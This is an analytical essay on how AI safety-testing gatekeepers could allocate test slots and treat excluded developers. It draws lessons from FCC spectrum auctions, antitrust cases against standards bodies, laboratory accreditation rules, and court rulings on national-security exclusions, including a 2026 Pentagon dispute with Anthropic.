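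Auctions started in July 1994, with ten national licences for paging services. First-round bids passed $100 million, far more than most people expected, and the final total was $617 million. The FCC kept every licence open until bidding had stopped on all of them, so a company building a national network could see what each piece would cost before committing. By January 1997, licences for the next generation of mobile phones had drawn $20.3 billion in winning bids. Auctions took 233 days on average from application to award, compared with 412 for lotteries and 720 for comparative hearings, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was defending its own programme when it reported these figures, but the gap is large.

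Auction winners may also fail to pay. Congress wanted small firms to win some licences, so the FCC reserved one block for them, with discounts and ten years to pay. The small firms bid so hard against each other that higher prices cancelled out the discounts, and some could not pay. Pocket Communications sought bankruptcy protection owing $1.3 billion on 43 licences. The largest winner, NextWave, followed in 1998, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the FCC could not cancel its licences for non-payment. After 14 auctions, the FCC reported that it had collected a little over $13.6 billion, well short of what bidders had promised.

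Auctions also replaced official judgement at only one step. The FCC still decided which frequencies were for mobile phones, how large each licence was and who could bid. Three of the 102 largest mobile licences were not auctioned because an older policy reserved them for companies that had pioneered the technology. A participant in a House hearing, *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions 1994 (1994)*, estimated that the pioneers' licences were worth at least $500 million. In August 1994, the FCC decided to charge the pioneers 90% of market value.

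### What still restrains the FCC

The older safeguards still apply under auctions. The FCC must offer a hearing before it refuses an application, unless the applicant fails a published eligibility rule. The Supreme Court allowed that exception in 1956. It is sensible, because a hearing on whether a company owns too many stations is a waste of time if the rule is clear. A rejected applicant has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, as does anyone else "aggrieved or whose interests are adversely affected", which can include a competitor who stands to lose money. American exporters have no comparable protections, and Congress has largely barred them from court.

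The rules on private contacts are stricter than they were in Mack's day, and they vary with the type of case. In a contest between applicants, nobody may discuss the merits with commissioners or their staff unless the other parties can take part. In most rulemakings and many merger reviews, private meetings are allowed, but the visitor must file a public summary, usually within two business days. Most lobbying must stop about a week before a scheduled vote. The disclosure rule would suit a testing centre well. If it had applied in the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have had to file a public summary of what Sam Altman discussed with Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent about releasing GPT-5.6.

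Disclosure makes bargaining visible but does not stop it, and the takeover of Paramount by Skydance, a film and television company, shows how much room for it remains. Paramount owned CBS, so the FCC had to approve the transfer of its station licences. There was no rival applicant, and in such cases, as Williams noted, the law forbids the FCC to consider whether another buyer would be better. The FCC decides only whether the transfer serves the public interest, the standard set in 1934, without the joint hearings or points used to compare rival applicants.

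Early in July 2025, Paramount paid $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris. On July 24, the FCC voted two to one to approve Paramount's merger with Skydance, more than a year after the companies announced it. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias, and to run no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, welcomed the promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, objecting to government interference in a newsroom.

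Paramount denied that the settlement was connected to the review, and no known document proves that it was. Skydance's promises are easier to judge. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters, so the agency would have struggled to impose an ombudsman by order. But it could accept Skydance's offer to appoint one, and Skydance had no reason to appeal an approval it had wanted for a year. Nvidia's 15% payment and Anthropic's promise to work on protocols for future releases arose in much the same way. A gatekeeper can get more from a company awaiting a decision than from one it has refused, because a refused company can sue.

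### How to share out scarce test slots

A test slot differs from a frequency in helpful ways. It lasts weeks rather than years, nobody needs to own it afterwards, and a government can create more by hiring testers. Developers who miss out have to wait, but they can still get a slot later. Until there are enough testers, the gatekeeper must decide the order in which developers are tested.

First come, first served is the easiest method to run and the hardest to corrupt, provided that the queue is public. It favours whoever hears about the rules first, which in 2026 meant the few companies that officials had briefed on the American framework. It also encourages developers to book places for models that do not exist yet. Requiring developers to have a finished model when they apply would prevent most of that. But a harmless customer-service bot would still go ahead of a model that can break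 into networks if the bot's developer applied a day earlier.

A lottery would give Halden the same chance as Google, and nobody could win by knowing a commissioner. Speculation like that of the 1980s would be less of a problem, because companies would have to submit a working model to enter and the rules could forbid them from selling their slots. Large developers could still improve their odds by entering several versions of one model, so the rules would need to limit entries per company. The serious objection is that a lottery would select models without regard to risk. It therefore makes most sense among models that look equally risky, where officials have no good reason to prefer one and any preference would be suspect.

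Auctions would often give slots to the companies with the most customers, whose mistakes would reach the most people, and the money could pay for more testers. But Coase's argument for auctions depends on the buyer getting most of the benefit, and the main benefit of a safety test goes to people a dangerous model might harm, who are not bidding. Bazelon and colleagues raised a similar concern about spectrum, where markets undervalue uses such as national security. A small laboratory about to release a powerful model for free might bid nothing, and a developer that feared the result would bid low. Bidding would probably cancel out any discounts for small firms, as it did in the 1990s. The gatekeeper would also earn more by keeping slots scarce. A flat fee, waived for small developers, could raise money without letting the richest company go first.

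Ranking by risk is the only method that serves the purpose of testing, but it brings back the old difficulties. The centre has to guess how dangerous a model is before testing it. Loose criteria leave room for another Mack, and developers will adapt their behaviour to exact ones. A company that wants a government test to show its customers will exaggerate the danger, while one that fears a delayed release will play it down. The ranking also favours the largest developers, whose models are usually the most capable, and Halden might wait indefinitely behind them unless the centre sets a maximum wait or reserves some slots.

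These problems are more manageable than the FCC's were. The ranking could use facts that are hard to fake, such as the computing power used in training or whether the developer will release the weights. The centre would also learn quickly whether its predictions were accurate, because it could compare every test result with the predicted risk. If low-ranked models kept turning out to be dangerous, it could change the criteria within months. It should publish the comparison so that the developers of low-ranked models could check it too.

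## Standards bodies and product testers: when competitors control the test

Richard Mack took money from a friend of an applicant for Channel 10, but none of the applicants sat on the FCC. In product safety, companies often do sit on the bodies that judge their products. The engineers who understand gas heaters mostly work for companies that make them, so American manufacturers have long written safety standards together in private associations, some of which also run the tests. AI testing draws on a similarly small pool of experts.

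Companies shut out by such bodies have mostly challenged them under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that proves such an agreement cost it money can collect three times its losses.

### A seal of approval for gas heaters

The American Gas Association tested gas heaters and gave its seal to those that passed, but it refused to approve one made by Radiant Burners. The company sued the association and ten of its members, including pipeline companies, gas distributors and rival manufacturers. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that competitors influenced them, and that two distributors refused to supply gas for its heaters. In its amended complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) added that practically all the gas utilities belonged to the association. A customer could therefore buy the heater and be unable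 to get gas for it.

The trial judge dismissed the case, but in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court sent it back, holding that the allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. The Court relied on a 1959 decision under which a group boycott is unlawful even if its victim is so small that losing it makes little difference to the market. That rule matters to a small developer like the fictional Halden, whose disappearance would hardly change the price of AI.

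This is the antitrust case closest to exclusion from AI testing, because it combines a voluntary private test, rivals with influence over it, and a third party that acts on the result. But the Court assumed the allegations were true and did not find that anyone had rigged a test. The seal mattered mainly because the gas companies acted on it. For Halden, the equivalent would be a cloud provider that hosted only models approved by one evaluator. That provider might well be a competitor too, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and develop their own models.

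### An unofficial letter about a boiler part

A heating boiler can explode if it runs short of water. The code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body with more than 90,000 members, therefore required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the bottom of the gauge. By 1984, 46 states had made the boiler code law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these cutoffs until a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling an electronic one. Some versions had a time delay, so that ordinary turbulence in the water would not keep switching the boiler off. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

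*American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a Texas A&M University teaching case for engineers, describes how McDonnell & Miller's head of sales tried to get a ruling that a time delay broke the code. His colleague John James was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of that part of the code, and had played a leading role in writing it. In April 1971 the two men had dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who agreed with their reading. James drafted a letter to ASME that asked for an interpretation but didn't mention Hydrolevel, and Hardin suggested changes. ASME's staff then forwarded the letter to Hardin as the appropriate expert.

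Hardin answered the inquiry without consulting the subcommittee, which the rules allowed if the reply was "unofficial". The reply went out on ASME's stationery, signed by a full-time employee. It stated only that a cutoff must operate immediately, but McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was dangerous.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter in early 1972 from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion, then helped draft a critical part of the reply, which confirmed some of what Hardin had written. Hydrolevel never sold enough to survive and went bankrupt.

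McDonnell & Miller settled the lawsuit for $750,000, and the insurance company that employed Hardin settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial because it believed that it had gained nothing and should not pay for volunteers who were serving their own ends. The jury set damages at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the settlements and tripled the rest, which produced a judgment of $7.5 million, and ASME appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

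The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable, six votes to three, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The majority held it responsible for anyone who acted with its "apparent authority", meaning anyone outsiders would naturally take to be speaking for it. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for abuses it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees. A second trial on damages produced a smaller award, and the parties settled for $4.75 million.

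The Hydrolevel case is probably the best guide to recusal in expert committees, because a simple rule would have missed most of what went wrong. James left the discussion but came back for the drafting, where a few words can decide what a ruling means. Hardin did not work for a rival of Hydrolevel, so a rule about employees and shareholders might not have covered him. His conflict was that he had promised an answer over dinner and then edited the question. The Texas A&M case quotes a review which suggests that Hardin could have passed the letter to the subcommittee without James, or told ASME's staff that he had already committed himself.

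Strict recusal also has a drawback, since James knew the clause better than almost anyone. A testing body could let someone in that position declare their interest, answer questions openly, and then leave before the others decide or write anything.

ASME's own reforms went further than recusal. It required at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation. It also printed on its letterhead that anyone who thought an interpretation unfair could appeal, required staff and volunteers to sign conflict-of-interest statements, and started publishing its replies to unusual questions every month. Publication was probably the most useful change, because Hydrolevel had lost most of a year to a letter it did not know existed. Publishing questions before answering them would be better still, because Hydrolevel would have recognised at once that a general question about "a cutoff with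 a time delay" was really about its product.

### The stamp that foreign manufacturers couldn't get

The government was already suing ASME over its boiler committee when James and Hardin met for dinner. Manufacturers stamped an ASME symbol on boilers that met the code, so inspectors and buyers didn't have to check for themselves, and many large buyers insisted on the stamp. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its complaint, *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1970), that ASME had consistently refused the stamp to manufacturers outside the United States and Canada, however good their boilers were. In 1969, seven of the nine members of the committee's executive worked for domestic manufacturers or for companies that supplied or insured them.

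ASME settled without a trial and without admitting anything. The judgment that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered in September 1972 required it to:

- publish, within 90 days, a fair written procedure through which foreign manufacturers could earn the stamp on an equal basis with domestic ones;
- inspect foreign plants to the same standards, with about as many inspectors, equally qualified, as it would send to a similar plant at home;
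- charge foreign manufacturers the same rate for inspectors' time, and divide travel costs between plants in the same area where practicable;
- give specific written reasons whenever it turned a foreign applicant down;
- keep its records on these applications for at least five years, and let the Justice Department examine them.

This is close to a ready-made answer to exclusion by unequal terms, since Halden could check a promise of "about as many testers, equally qualified." But the judgment set no deadline for handling applications and provided no appeal short of going back to court. It also required ASME only to treat foreign manufacturers as well as domestic ones. That would not have helped Hydrolevel, a domestic manufacturer whose dispute with the same committee was under way when the judge signed the judgment, and it protects foreign manufacturers less if the committee treats domestic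 ones badly.

### How 230 new members kept out plastic pipe

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, the most influential set of wiring rules in the United States. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Indian Head had started making conduit from polyvinyl chloride plastic, which it described as cheaper to install, easier to bend and less prone to short circuits. One of the association's expert panels approved it. It then needed only the votes of a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

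Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied alone found 155, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

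Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which rejected the appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking any. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that the companies had broken no rule, and found that they had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury still decided that Allied had subverted the process, and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages before tripling.

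Allied's main defence was the *Noerr* doctrine, which protects companies that lobby the government together, even if they hope to ruin a competitor. Allied argued that persuading the association was much the same as lobbying a legislature, since 25 states and the District of Columbia adopted the code word for word. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). No government had given the association official authority, and some of the voters had a financial interest in the result. Justice Brennan wrote that obeying the association's rules was no excuse if those rules lacked safeguards against bias by members with something to gain.

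Justice White's dissent raises a serious concern that if experts risk a lawsuit whenever they argue that a rival's product is dangerous, some will keep quiet about real dangers. Legislatures trust these codes because they come from people who understand the products, and those people mostly work for the companies that make and sell them. The majority answered that its ruling covered only people who take part in the decision, not those who try to persuade someone else. The distinction helps, but a company's engineer often does both.

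### Cut off without a reason

Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas that depended on private telephone lines to larger firms for trading. The larger firms needed the New York Stock Exchange's permission for these connections. The Exchange gave temporary approval in 1958, but in February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect him. He telephoned, wrote, and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that their policy was not to give reasons. One firm soon stopped operating, and the other shrank.

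In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), Justice Goldberg began by treating the cutoff of a broker's telephone lines as a group boycott, which would normally be illegal. Federal law required the Exchange to police its members, and that could justify some boycotts, but not one imposed without an explanation or a chance to reply. The Court did not consider whether the Exchange had good grounds. Its reasons for requiring these procedures would apply to any tester. People make fewer wild accusations when they know they must present them to the accused, the accused can often clear up a mistake, and a court can't review a decision if nobody will reveal why it was made.

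The Exchange objected that hearings would be slow and that its informants might face defamation suits. The Court replied that members accused of breaking the rules already had a right to a hearing, so the Exchange could evidently manage hearings, and could hold them in private.

For two decades, some lower courts read *Silver* broadly. In 1978 Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest, expelled Pacific Stationery without notice, a hearing or an explanation. A federal appeals court thought the lack of procedure was enough to make the expulsion illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 7–0, in 1985. Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that antitrust law does not itself require private ventures to follow any procedure. *Silver* was different because the Exchange had a statutory role in regulating the market, and the Court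 was deciding how far that role excused otherwise illegal conduct.

To rely on the near-automatic ban on boycotts, an excluded company must therefore show that the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Pacific had not tried to show either. It could still buy from the cooperative at the members' price, but it lost the annual rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year. A company without such proof has to show that the exclusion harmed competition more than it helped, which takes longer and costs more.

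So if Halden were refused by one of five evaluators that customers trusted equally, it would probably have no antitrust claim, however badly the evaluator handled the refusal. If banks accepted only one evaluator's report, its case would be much stronger. Because a company would need to point to lost customers, the law is least useful to one that hasn't lost them yet.

### Where antitrust law stops

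These cases largely don't apply to federal agencies. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service could not be sued under the antitrust laws because it was part of the government, and the same reasoning would protect CAISI. The cases do apply to private evaluators and to industry groups that set standards. The scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic has been working on with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be an obvious candidate for such a case if the companies used it to shut somebody out, though no one has suggested that they will.

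Allied Tube's defence would work for companies that lobby the government directly. If the largest developers persuaded the White House to adopt a testing rule that Halden could not meet, *Noerr* would almost certainly protect them, but they could face triple damages for voting for the same rule in a private standards body. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer private meetings with officials to committees that publish their minutes, which disadvantages everyone left out of those meetings.

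Damages also leave much of the harm uncompensated. Indian Head recovered only for sales it lost through the code's own effect on the market, not for those it lost because governments had turned the code into law. It waited eight years from the vote to the final ruling, and Hydrolevel waited eleven from Hardin's letter to the Supreme Court's decision. A developer whose model is out of date within a year needs rules that work inside the testing body, without a lawsuit.

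Congress has given standards bodies a reason to adopt such rules. Under a 2004 law, an organisation that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission pays only single damages if it loses an antitrust case over its standards. To qualify, its procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The law doesn't extend this protection to participating companies, so a company in Allied Tube's position would still owe triple damages.

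### Rules on balance and dominance

Those five qualities come from the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Walls & Ceilings' *Alternatives to LEED*, a trade-press article about building standards, quotes the circular's definition of due process, which includes adequate notice of meetings, enough time to study drafts, access to other participants' objections and an impartial way of resolving them. The circular binds agencies, but it doesn't give an excluded company a right to sue.

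The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) puts similar principles into practice. It accredits other organisations to write standards and approves their work as American National Standards. Under its rules (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may state a position, have it considered, and appeal. Fees must not keep people out, and organisations may not make voting depend on membership of another body or impose unreasonable technical qualifications. Every accredited organisation must have an appeals process for procedural complaints, including complaints about inaction, so a company can appeal if a committee never considers its proposal. ANSI (2026) warned that organisations risked losing their accreditation if they failed to confirm by March 9, 2026 that they complied with the current rules.

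Two of the rules deal directly with competitors. Balance means committees should include different kinds of interest, usually producers, users and a general group such as academics. ANSI's traditional benchmark is that no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing safety standards, or a majority on any other. emilspec's *Due Process*, a guide to standards written outside government, sets out the related dominance rule, that no single category, person or organisation may control the process.

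A one-third limit on developers' seats only narrowly prevents them from blocking a test. Suppose a committee on AI safety tests has 18 members: six from developers, six from customers such as banks and hospitals, and six independent experts. ANSI's usual measure of consensus is that most members vote and at least two-thirds of the votes, ignoring abstentions, are in favour. If the six developers oppose a new test and everyone else supports it, it passes by 12 votes to 6, exactly two-thirds. But if one hospital abstains, the result is 11 to 6, or 65%, and the test fails, so the developers need only one friendly customer to block it.

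Committee members can also be hard to categorize. Amazon develops models, rents computing power to other developers, owns part of Anthropic and uses AI throughout its business, so it could plausibly belong to two of the three groups. The "producer" group includes companies with opposing interests. Steel and plastic manufacturers would both count as producers of conduit, so a committee balanced across the three groups could have six members from steel companies and none from plastic. In the same way, developers who publish their models' weights could lose out to those who keep them private, and Halden could easily be outvoted by five larger companies in its own group. A committee on AI tests should probably first divide the developers' seats by company size and by whether the company releases its weights.

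The dominance rule is meant to cover such cases, but it is much harder to apply than a limit on seats. ANSI (2026) considered an appeal over a standard for training forensic document examiners. The appellant argued that an unbalanced committee had abandoned the flexible approach of earlier documents, which for 20 years had allowed trainees to spread the equivalent of two years' full-time training over up to four years. Such an argument is hard to prove, because a balanced committee might also have preferred the stricter rule.

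ANSI's approval does not guarantee that a standard is fair, either. The 1981 electrical code, which left out plastic conduit after the packed meeting, was an American National Standard.

### Laboratories and certifiers

ANSI's rules apply to the people who write a standard, and separate rules apply to those who test products against it. The two most widely used come from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories, which measure things and report the results, and ISO/IEC 17065 is for certifiers, which decide whether a product passes. Accreditation bodies inspect organisations that want to show they comply.

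| Protection | ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories | ISO/IEC 17065, for certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and deal with them | The same, and it may not make the products it certifies or sell its clients advice on them |
| Access | No rule | Must serve all applicants within its field, whatever their size or memberships |
| Who decides | No separate decision | Someone who did not do the evaluation |
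| Reasons for refusal | No rule | Must tell the applicant why it refused certification |
| Complaints | Someone not involved in the original work must decide or approve the answer | The same, for appeals as well |
| Deadline | None | None |

The access rule would have helped Radiant Burners. A certifier can't favour members of an association or impose undue financial conditions, although it may turn away an applicant for a good reason, such as illegal activity. But a certifier chooses its own field, and an evaluator that defined its field as "models from developers with more than $1 billion in revenue" would exclude Halden while claiming to serve everyone in that field. An accreditation body should object, because the rule requires certifiers to ignore size.

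Most AI evaluators currently look more like laboratories than certifiers, because they report what a model did and leave others to draw conclusions. They therefore fall under the weaker set of rules in these standards. If customers or governments treat the report as a pass or a fail, the evaluator is doing a certifier's job and should accept a certifier's duties. Neither standard sets a time limit, so neither does much to prevent evaluators from ignoring applications. They also don't stop applicants from choosing and paying their testers, as AI companies are now starting to do with their auditors.

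### Several laboratories instead of one

Another way to weaken a gatekeeper's power is to allow competing gatekeepers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, adopted rules in the early 1970s requiring much electrical equipment to be approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". The rules gave Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual as examples but provided no workable way for others to qualify. MET, a smaller laboratory in Baltimore, sued, and OSHA agreed in the settlement to propose new rules.

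OSHA finished the rules in April 1988. Any laboratory can now apply. It must show that it can do the tests, inspect factories where necessary to check that later products match the one it approved, and handle complaints fairly. It must also be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and sellers whose equipment it tests, and of the employers who use that equipment. OSHA publishes its preliminary finding on each application for public comment and must give reasons if it rejects a laboratory. Recognition lasts five years and covers only named test standards, and OSHA can withdraw it. OSHA gave UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years, after which they had to qualify like everyone else. MET became the first new laboratory in 1989.

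OSHA now recognises about twenty laboratories and treats their marks as equivalent. The American Gas Association's laboratory passed to one of them, CSA. A heater maker that thinks CSA is favouring a rival can go to another laboratory recognised for the same standard, without having to prove a conspiracy or wait for an appeal.

OSHA is still a gatekeeper in the new system, because it decides which laboratories may test. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA was taking about two years on average to decide on a new laboratory. But a slow decision about a laboratory does less damage than a slow decision about a product, as long as manufacturers can use other laboratories in the meantime.

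Companies that can choose their tester may pick the most lenient one. The best evidence comes from vehicle emissions tests. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. All the garages were supposed to apply the same official limits, so a shared standard did not prevent leniency.

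Electrical testing has some protection that the garages lacked. A driver wants only the certificate, but a company that sells a faulty heater may face lawsuits and recalls, so it has some reason to want the laboratory to find the fault. OSHA also audits the laboratories. AI developers are somewhere in between. A scandal would hurt them, but a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital mostly harms people who never bought it. Electrical laboratories also share detailed published standards, while AI evaluators still design many of their own tests, so a lenient evaluator could present an easy test as a different method.

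Being able to choose a tester matters most to a developer before a test begins, when a tester might refuse it or keep it waiting. Developers mostly shop for a lenient tester afterwards, when they dislike a result, so a testing scheme could set different rules for the two stages. Before a test, a developer such as Halden could leave any queue and take its model to another recognised evaluator. Once a test had started, it could still get a second opinion, but the new evaluator and anyone relying on the result would receive the first evaluator's report. The government could also retest a random sample of approved models and publish how often each evaluator had missed a problem.

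None of this would work for the NSA's classified cyber tests, because no competing laboratory can run the same tests. A developer that thinks the agency got a result wrong may not be allowed to see the evidence.

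## Challenging an exclusion based on secret evidence

A developer that disputes one of the NSA's classified test results can't take its model to a competing laboratory, so its last resort would be a court. American judges have been fairly willing to make the government show a company the unclassified evidence against it, even in national security cases, but much more reluctant to overrule the government's decision.

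### Wind farms near a Navy bombing range

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives of Sany, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer, bought four small firms developing wind farms in Oregon. The sites lay in and around airspace that the US Navy uses for bombing practice. Ralls told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that reviews foreign purchases, about the deal only after it had closed. CFIUS ordered construction to stop. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days. He cited credible evidence of a threat to national security but did not disclose that evidence.

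The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Ralls could still claim a denial of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property. But the judge dismissed the claim, finding that Ralls had lost nothing the Constitution protects and had received enough procedure anyway.

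Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote the D.C. Circuit opinion reversing that ruling, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). The court held that because Ralls had owned the projects under state law from the day the purchase closed, the government owed it notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut that evidence. Before this decision, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the government typically shared none of its grounds, classified or not.

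After the ruling, the government could still withhold classified evidence, and courts still could not review whether the President had judged the danger correctly. Obama could have read Ralls's reply and issued the same order again. The two sides settled in 2015 without a judge having decided whether the wind farms threatened the Navy, and Sany announced that Ralls could sell the projects to a buyer of its choosing.

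Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) noted that most buyers notify CFIUS before a deal closes, when they don't yet own anything outright, so they may have no property for due process to protect. A careful buyer could end up with weaker rights than Ralls, which completed its purchase before notifying CFIUS. The same could happen in AI. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and had customers to lose when the June export letter arrived. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 as the government asked, so it would have had less existing business to show a judge. No court has considered this comparison.

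### Blacklists and the right to reply

In August 2026 the same appeals court extended these protections to a company that had lost no property. In 2024 the Pentagon had included Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, in its published list of "Chinese military companies" without giving it a chance to reply beforehand. In the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia applied the "stigma-plus" test, under which a company has a right to due process if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and barred it from competing for certain government contracts and grants.

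The Pentagon argued that a warning would let companies hide their foreign ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court accepted that a specific danger of this kind could justify acting before giving notice, but the Pentagon had not explained how it applied to Hesai, which was publicly traded and already on an earlier version of the list. The Pentagon also argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The judges refused to assume that a reply would have been useless, since the Pentagon had not given Hesai a chance to make one.

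Hesai won two and a half years after its first listing, but the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing. The Pentagon had already published a new list in June that included Hesai.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The best-known American dispute over excluding an AI developer was about how the military could use its models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited, among other uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

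On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he warned, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that military contractors were barred from "any commercial activity" with the company.

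Anthropic then received formal letters under two procurement laws on March 4. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national-security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, to include manipulation of a product by "any person". An excluded supplier has 60 days to challenge a decision under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Challenges under the older law go to an ordinary trial court, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in both Washington and California. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the written determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

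### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the California case continued, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The first claim was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties. If it did, the government had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. The government argued that it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. But the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael also complained of Anthropic's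 "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

On due process, Lin relied on *Ralls* and *Hesai*. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version itself. The company could have explained this in a letter, but it learned of the accusation only after it had sued. On March 17 Michael repeated the warning to the court. A week later he had dropped it and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

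Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground on which American courts strike down an agency's reasoning. Suppose Congress tells a testing centre to keep models that can break into defended networks out of federal use, and the centre rejects a model from Halden. A judge will review the centre's reasoning using the file it had when it decided, without rerunning the test. Halden wins if the centre relied on something Congress never meant it to consider, such as Halden's criticism of the centre in a newspaper, or ignored something important, such as a repair Halden made before the decision. Halden also wins if the centre's explanation is wildly implausible or contradicts the file, for example by reporting eight successful break-ins when the log shows three. But if the log does show eight and the centre explained why eight is too many, Halden loses, even if the judge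 would have allowed nine. If Halden wins, the judge will usually send the case back to the centre, which may reject the model again for a better reason.

Michael's memo failed this check in several ways. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The statute required a discussion of milder measures, but the file contained none. The Pentagon's regulations also assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon replied that a reorganisation had given the job to Michael's office. Even if that is true, Michael was assessing Anthropic while negotiating with it.

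### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they weighed its financial losses against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

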